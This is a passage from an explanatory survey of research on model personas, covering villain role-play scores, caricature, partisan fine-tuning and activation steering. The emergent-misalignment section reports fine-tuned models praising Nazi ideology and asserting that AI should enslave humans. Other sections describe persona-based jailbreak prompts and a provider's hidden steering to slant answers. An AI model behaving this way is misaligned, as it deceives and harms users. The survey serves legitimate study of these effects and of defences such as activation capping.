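Their own figures for single traits make this less convincing. Loyalty had a penalty of 3.43 among paragons, about the same as manipulativeness among egoists (3.42). Among villains, the penalty for loyalty was 3.74, higher than deceitfulness at 3.54. It is hard to see why safety training would make loyalty difficult to portray. Each character has six or seven traits on average, so a trait's penalty may partly reflect the other traits that tend to appear with it. That would also weaken the evidence about deceit.

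The size of the drop at each level also counts against an explanation based on harmful content. An egoist can haggle, flatter and break promises without breaking a safety rule. If such rules were the main obstacle, villains should be much harder to play than egoists, but they are only slightly harder. The scores better fit the explanation that models are trained to be considerate and cooperative in general.

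Scarcity in the training data looks like a poor explanation for the drop at egoists, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons and models still play them much worse. Models may have read too little about villains, who make up only 2.6% of the collection's characters. The collection is only a rough guide to what models read in training, however.

Scarcity of examples may still matter for villains. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on role-play dialogue and varied the share that came from villains between 0% and 50%. As the share rose, the model got better at matching characters' knowledge and style, and at responding as a negative character would in social situations, but its scores on tests about offensive and biased content got worse. More examples clearly helped, which fits the scarcity explanation. But the result also fits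 Yi and colleagues' explanation, since the villains' lines may have undone some of the model's safer habits while teaching it the role.

The raters, which are themselves language models, may also be a cause. Deceit is difficult to grade because a good manipulator often seems kind. A rater that mistakes the character's charm for kindness will deduct points for being out of character, and this mistake becomes more likely as the performance improves. The scenes also differ between levels, with paragons often facing moral dilemmas and villains getting scenes meant to show their malice.

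A direct test would have people judge versions of one model with and without safety training. Yi and colleagues tested only leading chat models, all of which have some safety training. Their scores are good evidence that current models portray selfish characters less faithfully by the raters' standards, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Caricature

A persona can take the expected position on every question and still portray a group poorly. A model may associate the group mainly with a few conspicuous themes and bring them up whatever the subject, as happened with the nonbinary persona in Cheng and colleagues' study. "Minority" here refers to a group of people, whatever their opinions.

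Liu and colleagues found that giving a persona an opinion that is rare in its group can somewhat reduce caricature. Exaggeration, which measures how strongly the group dominates the persona's text, averaged 0.146 for congruous personas and 0.114 for incongruous ones, whose opinions are atypical of their group. They had expected this because an incongruous persona calls for less of the group's stereotypical language. Semantic diversity also fell, though only from 0.431 to 0.416. However, an atypical opinion also makes the persona harder for the model to maintain.

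These measures compare a model's statements only with other statements by the same model. They can show that a persona keeps returning to its identity, but not whether members of the group would recognize themselves in it. This matters most for small groups, because a model's training data may include more writing about them by outsiders than by members.

#### QuirkyMind, an attempted remedy

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) proposes QuirkyMind, a training method meant to preserve a persona's atypical opinions. Each persona is a real respondent to a Pew survey, and the model has to predict that person's answers from a short backstory, such as their political leaning and income. The respondents in the final test do not appear in the training data.

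Chu and colleagues keep the model's original parameters fixed and train small additions to it. A separate program condenses the backstory and a question into a list of numbers. A small trained network then turns the list into 32 "soft tokens", vectors that the model processes along with the words of the prompt.

Training then goes through a series of questions and alternates between two goals. One is to bring the model's internal state closer to the answer that the person really gave than to the other options. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

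$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{s(r')}}$$

where $r$ is the person's answer, the sum runs over all the options, and $s$ measures how similar the internal state is to an option. If there are two options and the state is equally similar to both, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It approaches zero as the right answer pulls ahead. The other goal is to make the model more likely to write the words of that answer. At the end, Chu and colleagues train a set of small matrices that adjust the model's weights for the final task, a common technique called LoRA.

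They tested the method on three open-weight models, with questions from seven surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and science:

| Model | Accuracy with a prompt alone | Accuracy with QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.1% | 37.6% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 27.4% | 38.9% |

The gains are considerable, but the models still get about three answers in five wrong. Many of the questions shown in the paper have four options, including "Refused", so random guessing on those would be right about a quarter of the time. On religion, all three models stayed below 20% accuracy even after training, and Llama did slightly worse than before training.

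The political results are erratic. With only a prompt, all three models scored 13.8%. With one question and answer as context, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.6 points. Two runs at 13.8% and 47.2% would produce exactly those figures, and Mistral also scored 47.2% with the full method. Different models would be unlikely to get identical scores if they judged each person separately. More likely, they gave nearly everyone the same answer, and training sometimes switched them to a more popular one. In that case, much of the improvement on politics came from learning what most respondents think, which does little to capture an individual's particular views.

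Llama's reported political scores are also inconsistent. Chu and colleagues report 48.4% overall, but 17.9% for congruous cases and 12.3% for incongruous ones, and an overall score cannot be higher than both of its parts. If the true overall score were still 13.8%, Llama's average across the seven surveys would be about 36% instead of 40.7%.

The method did improve accuracy on incongruous cases, by 8.7 points for Qwen and 11.4 for Mistral. But congruous cases improved even more, so the gap between the two grew from 1.5 to 3.3 points for Qwen and from 1.7 to 2.4 for Mistral. (Chu and colleagues count a case as incongruous when the person's view differs from the most common one in the group. By that definition, 61% of their cases are incongruous, so the typical group member is the exception.)

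QuirkyMind also did not clearly reduce caricature. On a separate set of everyday personas, it produced more varied wording than three other training methods, but its exaggeration score was 0.862, compared with 0.725 for ordinary LoRA training. Only one of the three methods scored higher than QuirkyMind.

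## What does fine-tuning on one-sided text change?

Fine-tuning a model on one-sided text changes its default persona, so that it takes a side without being told to. In 2023, a few hundred hand-picked answers and less than $300 were enough. But the effect is hard to confine, because models learn a community's manner and associations along with its opinions, and they sometimes change their answers on subjects the training text never mentioned. Most of the experiments used the views of a major party or a large demographic group, so they are better evidence about one-sidedness than about rare opinions.

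### How the training works

Suppose the gardening magazine wants to build its anti-lawn columnist into the model. Its developer could collect a few thousand forum posts by people who have given up their lawns, pair each post with the question it answers, and train an existing model on the pairs. The developer would then test the model on questions it hasn't seen, since a model can memorize its training answers without learning a general view.

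For each example, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the question and the earlier part of the answer. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so tokens with low probability influence training most.

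The loss has no term for opinion. It falls when the model learns anything that makes the gardeners' posts easier to predict, including their slang, favorite subjects and sentence length. The developer chooses the text but has little control over which of its patterns the model learns.

Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices:

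$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} AB$$

If $W$ is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries. $A$ has 4096 rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and 4096 columns, so their product is the same size as $W$. With a rank $r$ of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as $W$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The trained matrices form an adapter, which anyone running the model can switch on or off, so one model can serve many personas.

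### Early partisan models

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and Reddit posts instead of questions and answers. They used separate left-wing, right-wing and neutral collections, with hateful text filtered out. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis of the Political Compass. Most of the other shifts were small, and neither more text nor more passes through it moved RoBERTa to the extremes.

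RoBERTa fills in blanks and cannot hold a conversation, so the team inferred its opinions from whether it filled a gap with words like "agree" or "oppose". This is weak evidence of how it would argue. The one-sided training also somewhat affected how well RoBERTa detected hate speech after the team trained it for that task. The version trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 89.9% for the version trained on left-wing news. On hate speech against white people, the Reddit version scored 86.9% and the news version 86.2%.

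*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) reports a clearer result from a proprietary model. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to turn a GPT-3.5 model into RightWingGPT, a model meant to favor low taxes, traditional families and a strong military. He began with 354 answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, which he selected by hand. Another OpenAI model then reworded the questions to produce more examples, which probably explains why Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems* mentions about 5,000 data points.

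RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-center answers on political tests that Rozado had left out of the training data, but those tests closely resembled the ones he had trained it on. The evidence that it produced the same views in conversation is weaker. It comes from a private demonstration where everyone he had invited agreed that the model leaned right.

A year later, Rozado described a larger attempt with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He fine-tuned LeftWingGPT on 34,434 pieces of text, including articles from *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*, and a new RightWingGPT on 31,848, including articles from *National Review*. He fine-tuned a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on a think tank's writing about reconciling the two sides. The left-wing and right-wing models' test scores moved in the intended directions, and DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the center.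 *How Chatbots became Political* puts the training cost of the two partisan models at about $2,000.

Some of the training text consisted of partisan answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo itself had written on request, so the model could already argue for the right when asked. At least for these answers, fine-tuning changed the model's default voice to one it could already produce.

### Learning from a community

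Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, wanted models that spoke like particular groups of people. They used Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, whose rules reserve the answers for members of one group, and collected up to about 20,000 question-answer pairs for each of 11 groups. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each group on the open-weight model Llama 2 13B. (They call the result a mixture of experts, but here the user picks the expert.)

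When asked about stricter gun laws, the conservative adapter called for more guns and the liberal adapter called for a national registry. The adapter trained on a women's forum supported stricter laws and also claimed to be Australian, presumably because Australians had posted there. This is expected, because the training loss does not distinguish a group's opinions from other traits of the people who posted.

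Haller and colleagues mostly judged OpinionGPT's answers by reading them. Their data selection also makes the model a poor fit for incongruous personas. They trained it on the forum answers with the most upvotes, so opinions that were unpopular within their own forum had little chance of entering the training data. This selection would probably exclude answers in which a liberal supports more military spending. To train such a persona, a developer would need text by people who hold that combination of views.

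The amount of text matters too. *ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned models on speeches from the British parliament. It attributes how well the models matched a party mainly to the amount of data and the coherence of the party's ideology, and less to the party's size.

### Party manifestos and preference training

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained models with DPO instead of plain imitation. They turned statements from English-language party manifestos into 20,000 examples for a left-wing version of each model and 20,000 for a right-wing version. Each example paired a preferred reaction to a statement with a rejected one. Half of the statements were left-wing and half were right-wing, so a model could not do well by agreeing with everything.

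Fine-tuning moved Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in the intended direction on most issues in tests using statements from European voting-advice websites. They moved further to the right than to the left, which the team attributes to the models' left-leaning starting point. The shift carried over to German, French, Spanish and Italian, although all the training data was in English.

The models' free writing changed less than their questionnaire answers. When Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatization, almost all the models still leaned left, including the ones with right-wing training, though those leaned left less strongly. Training a model to choose between "agree" and "disagree" seems to affect those choices more than its prose, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated the training's effect.

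### Averages without the pattern

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers to each question closer to a group's answers without reproducing how the group's opinions correlate across questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of OpinionGPT built on the small model Phi-3 with ordinary Phi-3 given persona prompts. Both answered 193 World Values Survey questions as ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, with 500 answers sampled per question for each group.

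The first comparison was between how often the model and the survey respondents gave each answer. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to the survey than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts made the answers too uniform, sometimes reducing a group to a single stereotypical reply, while the fine-tuned model often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey had found.

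The team then checked whether the answers were linked in the right way. If groups that value family highly also tend to value respect for authority, the simulated groups should show the same link. The researchers calculated a correlation for every pair of questions and compared the simulated set of correlations with the real one. They also did this with averages for 12 broad topics. A score of 1 means the same pattern:

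| | Fine-tuned | Persona prompt | Survey with links scrambled | One half of the survey against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between questions | 0.090 | 0.158 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Links between topics | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Prompting did slightly better than fine-tuning, but both methods produced results much closer to scrambled data than to the real survey. On a separate measure of error in the size of the correlations, the fine-tuned model did slightly better for questions and slightly worse for topics.

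Each of these correlations is calculated from the average answers of just ten groups, several of which overlap, so it describes how opinions are linked across groups rather than within one. The models also answered every question separately, so no simulated German gave a full set of 193 answers that could be checked for consistency. Still, a developer who needs a believable set of voters should not assume that matching how often each answer occurs will produce believable combinations of opinions.

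### Opinions nobody trained

A model can also pick up views that its training data never mentions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic and factually defensible answers that favored free markets. The resulting model, Econ-Right, also shifted right on criminal justice, the environment and everyday tastes. Left-wing answers to the same questions shifted GPT-4.1 left by a similar amount. Fifty examples of workplace advice that framed problems in structural terms had about 90% of the effect of the left-wing economics data.

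Tone was part of the cause. The shift became weaker when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style without changing the content. They suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would.

Some of the answers were extreme. A judge model rated answers to two sets of 85 prompts, many of them leading, from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1:

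| Model | Prompts probing hard-right views | Prompts probing hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Econ-Right became about as extreme on the left-wing prompts as on the right-wing ones, which a new ideology can't easily explain. The training may also have made the model more willing to go along with a leading question. But that can't explain all of the change, because Econ-Right also gave extreme answers 28% of the time to eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", and the original model never did.

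Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts examples in the prompt. Prompting reproduced most of fine-tuning's shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. The comparison favors fine-tuning, though, because the prompts contained five examples and the training data contained 200. A few examples in a prompt may still be an easy way to see how training is likely to shift a model.

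The average shift was smaller in the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B (0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left) than in GPT-4.1 (0.19 and 0.17). Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the left-wing shift, and the right-wing shift remained significant in only 2 of 10 categories.

The direction of the change is not always predictable either. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, their political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean. When asked why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the southern model sometimes replied that it had meant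 to say 9. At least some of the change was confusion, which can easily look like a new opinion in questionnaire results.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

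Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, while someone who supplies it for a lesson is not. As with the economics answers, the model seems to learn what kind of speaker would have written the text. (Terry mentions a milder example, in which training on 19th-century bird names made a model act as if it lived in that century.)

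Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so post-training cannot be the sole cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of directions that exist in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%.

#### How far a trait spreads

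Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that how strongly a model learns a trait in one subject largely predicts how often it shows the trait in another. They trained five open-weight models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them on others. The two rates roughly follow a straight line after a probit transformation, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1):

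$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b \, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Suppose $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.5 (invented numbers). A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions on the trained subject should give them to about 50% of questions on the other subject. If gentler training leads to unsafe answers on only 50% of questions on the trained subject, the predicted rate on the other subject falls to 31%.

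Changing the LoRA rank or the usual settings that restrain training barely altered the slope $b$. These changes reduced the trait's spread mostly because the model learned the trait less well. Training only the last three layers did limit the spread of unsafe answers from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, with a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three. It made no such difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test political opinions, so a partisan columnist persona's opinions might spread like either trait.

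#### Reasons for caution

Emergent misalignment may be less likely when the training text comes from real people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause it, while synthetic question-answer pairs with the same content did. The two kinds of text differ in both format and authorship, so either could be responsible. OpinionGPT's training data falls in between because it consists of forum posts turned into questions and answers.

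*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more skeptical account. Narrow training did produce misalignment, but the researchers found it brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to realign the models almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again and again.

Fine-tuning does not always produce a coherent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that acted harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Asking a fine-tuned model about its values is therefore a poor test of how it will behave.

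*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also makes a model worse at playing distinct characters. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a model to play a villain may find it harder to prompt that model into other roles. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment, so an anti-Greta fine-tuned on false climate claims might differ from the original in more than its views on climate.

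### What the fine-tuning services allow

Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as did Graham and colleagues for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI is now closing it. Since July 2, 2026, the company has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organizations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. After that, hardly anyone outside the company will be able to repeat these experiments on the same models.

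While the service has been open, its screening has not kept out one-sided data. The economics and workplace examples that Graham and colleagues used all passed moderation. OpenAI also seems to check the finished model. In March 2026, a user on its developer forum reported that a job had failed at a stage named "moderation eval refusals_v3", which suggests a test of whether the model still refuses what it should. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it, which would explain such a test. But a model can pass the test and still have acquired a political lean, and a filter that checks training examples one at a time will miss a bias that only shows across all 200 of them.

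## What does steering a model's internal activations change?

Activation steering strengthens or weakens a trait or political lean without changing the prompt or the weights, and it allows finer control over strength than an instruction does. But a plain prompt usually works at least as well for getting a model to adopt a persona and degrades the text less. Steering vectors can also interfere with each other, and some have different effects once the model has adopted a persona.

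### Adding a vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The model predicts the next token from the list that comes out of the last layer. In the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The numbers at a given layer are activations, and together they form a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

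A persona vector is a direction in that space. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, for traits such as sycophancy, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, set out the recipe. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to avoid the trait. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

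$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait.

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) in answers with the trait and (1, 2) in answers without it, the persona vector would be the difference, (2, −1). If the activations were (1, 1) partway through a new answer, adding half the vector would change them to (2, 0.5).

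*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also uses the vector to measure a trait, by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector and adding up the results. In the example, the average answer without the trait scores 0 and the average answer with it scores 5. Steering raises the new answer's score from 1 to 3.5. According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers have used persona vectors to monitor shifts in a model's personality and to correct them during or after training.

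To steer a model toward the anti-lawn columnist, a developer would collect answers for and against lawns and build a steering vector from the two sets. The vector would also capture any other difference between them, such as the columnist's sarcasm, much as a model fine-tuned on a community's writing also learns its slang.

Steering changes numbers inside a model while it runs, so a developer needs either the weights or a provider that offers steering as a service. Providers can steer any model they run, and nothing in the prompt would reveal it. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) warn in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* that a provider could use such methods to slant its product on purpose.

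### A political direction

Kim and colleagues looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They prompted each model to begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. Political scientists had scored these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) from their votes. For every attention head, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts the politician's score from a weighted sum of the head's activations.

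The best probe in each model ranked unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15, and more flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The models might have memorized the scores of famous politicians, so the team also tested the probes on 400 news outlets. The correlation with the outlets' rated slant was still between 0.72 and 0.80.

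The team then used each probe's weights $\theta$ as a steering vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \sigma \, \theta$$

Here $x$ is a head's activations and $\sigma$ is their usual spread, so the same $\alpha$ is a comparable push in every head. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues at steering strengths from −30 to 30, and GPT-4o rated them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human annotators on a sample of the essays.

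Without steering, all three models averaged on the liberal side of the midpoint. Increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ made the text more conservative, but average ratings stayed between roughly 1.5 and 5.5, so even the strongest steering to the right left them well short of the conservative end of the scale. The correlation between $\alpha$ and rating was 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and less reliably on free speech. When $\alpha$ exceeded 30, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

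#### Invented quotations

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18, a trained probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Using the difference between the two parties' average activations instead gave 71.5%, where 50% is chance. This simpler method can therefore miss much of what a model encodes about a viewpoint.

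Tam then had the model complete 150 political prompts while steering it left or right. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system when steered left, and with a "nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It attributed the second phrase to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, but Tam could find no source for the quotation. Steering also led the model to invent quotations from Barack Obama, Anthony Fauci and others, which Tam considers more harmful than the change of opinion.

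The shifts were less systematic and predictable than Tam describes. Of the five prompts the paper prints in full, only those on Medicare and the minimum wage got answers that clearly changed sides as intended. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. It attacked the idea of adding judges to the Supreme Court when steered left and partly defended it when steered right. Removing the partisan direction didn't guarantee neutrality either, since the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. It also invented a newspaper byline with that direction removed, so partisan steering can't be the only cause of the fabrications.

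The method also works in languages other than English. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that a simple intervention shifted political answers in several languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) notes that vectors from different languages do not automatically line up, and maps them into a shared space before using them.

A left–right vector is poorly suited to producing unusual combinations of views. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up distinct political concepts. Creating an authoritarian left-wing persona, for example, would require combining at least two vectors, one for economics and one for state power.

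### Distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues found a direction in their 275 roles that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. They define this "assistant axis" as the model's average activations when it answers as itself, minus its average activations over all the roles it fully played.

Steering away from the assistant persona made models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, whatever role the models had been given.

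The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona, but not which persona it has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Steering along this axis could therefore weaken a model's default persona, but the prompt would still have to specify the unusual one.

Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to keep models near the default. Their method, activation capping, leaves the activations alone unless they fall too far from the assistant:

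$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the assistant axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, a model at 7 stays there and a model at 2 moves up to 5.

The team tested capping on prompts that assign a persona in order to get harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, math, instruction-following and emotional intelligence, but none of those tests measures how well a model plays a character. In a related experiment, the team steered Llama 3.3 70B toward its assistant persona while it played an eco-extremist, and the character recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. That is good for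 safety, but it might frustrate a novelist who needs a convincing extremist.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

Persona vectors look like sliders that can turn any trait up or down. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the team sorted the traits into three groups:

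- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds at most 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or the researchers cannot get usable examples of the trait.

| Kind of trait | Example | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
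|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | Empathy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | Sarcasm | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching (8) | Patience | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | Resourcefulness | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The models differed most on the generic traits, an early sign that published weights alone do not make a model easy to steer. The gpt-oss model refused to write any examples of an evil character, so the researchers had nothing to average into a vector for that trait, but they recovered one indirectly.

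Steering had its largest effects on traits that developers train models to avoid or tone down. Exaggeration changed most in both models, and sycophancy and hallucination were also easy to change. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable, and all ten were steerable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a disagreeable persona, because undesirable traits have the most room to increase.

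The categories have a weakness, because a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain more than 5 points and so counts as natural however responsive the model is. The audit did not systematically test subtracting vectors, which is how one would make a patient teacher impatient. It also lacked the usual control of adding a random vector of the same size to check that it does not have the same effect. The judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, so that model graded its own answers. None of the 53 traits was a political opinion.

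### Steering compared with prompting

*DIAL* (2026) has the most useful comparison with ordinary prompts. Its researchers tested seven personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic, humorous, impolite and optimistic), with ten answers to each of 20 questions per persona. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and the team kept the median. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B:

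| Method | Persona score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 12.1 | 98.3 |
| Prompt | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| Steering at 0.5 | 30.6 | 96.3 |
| Steering at 1 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| Steering at 2 | 90.9 | 73.9 |
| Prompt and steering at 1 | 94.2 | 78.5 |
| Prompt and steering at 2 | 94.8 | 68.1 |

Prompting alone produced the persona. Most of the starting score of 12.1 comes from optimism, on which the model scored 71.2 without being prompted for it. Prompting lowered coherence by 14 points, some of which may be unavoidable, since a character who makes things up will probably seem less coherent than a helpful assistant. Steering at full strength gave a slightly lower persona score than prompting and lowered coherence by another 10 points.

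The effect of steering varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering produced a higher persona score than prompting (84.8 vs. 76.9) but lower coherence (69.5 vs. 89.2). In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced a much lower persona score than prompting (53.6 vs. 91.9). Phi-4-14B refused the evil persona when prompted, and steering raised its score only to 24.4.

#### Control over strength

Steering's clear advantage is that it can adjust the strength of a persona. When the team stated a level in the prompt, on a scale up to 2, asking Gemma for 0.5 gave a persona score of 91.0 and asking for 2 gave 92.8. Steering at the same two levels gave 30.6 and 90.9. A developer who wants a columnist with only mild doubts about lawns will not get one by prompting for a quarter of the full effect.

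DIAL achieves this with a trained add-on of about 20 million parameters that learns to imitate classifier-free guidance, which researchers have also tried against persona drift. The guidance formula combines the model's word probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$p_{\alpha}(\text{word}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{without}}(\text{word})^{1-\alpha} \; p_{\text{with}}(\text{word})^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the next word can only be "lawn" or "meadow", and the instruction raises the probability of "meadow" from 20% to 50%. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the same 50%. At 0.5 it gives 33%, and at 2 it gives 80%.

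DIAL is a trained system, so its results overstate how well steering works in general. On AxBench, a benchmark in which models must include a given concept in their answers, DIAL reports overall scores out of 2 of 0.322 for steering with the plain difference between average activations, 1.049 for prompting, and 1.059 for its own method.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers an explanation for why simple steering vectors are weak. Heyman and Vandeputte fed a model the same answer with and without the prompt that had produced it, and compared the activations. The prompt had changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token. They then trained a small function to choose the strength for each token. They report that it beat other steering methods and compared well with prompting, although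 DIAL's AxBench table lists a single-layer version at 0.900, below the score for prompting.

Steering can also change during a conversation. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wanted a fictional texting partner who alternates between warm and distant. They wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies and used them to pick out a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B. Raising its activation increased the character's distance from about 1.1 to between 2.6 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, depending on the judge. With randomly chosen neurons, distance reached 2.0 at most.

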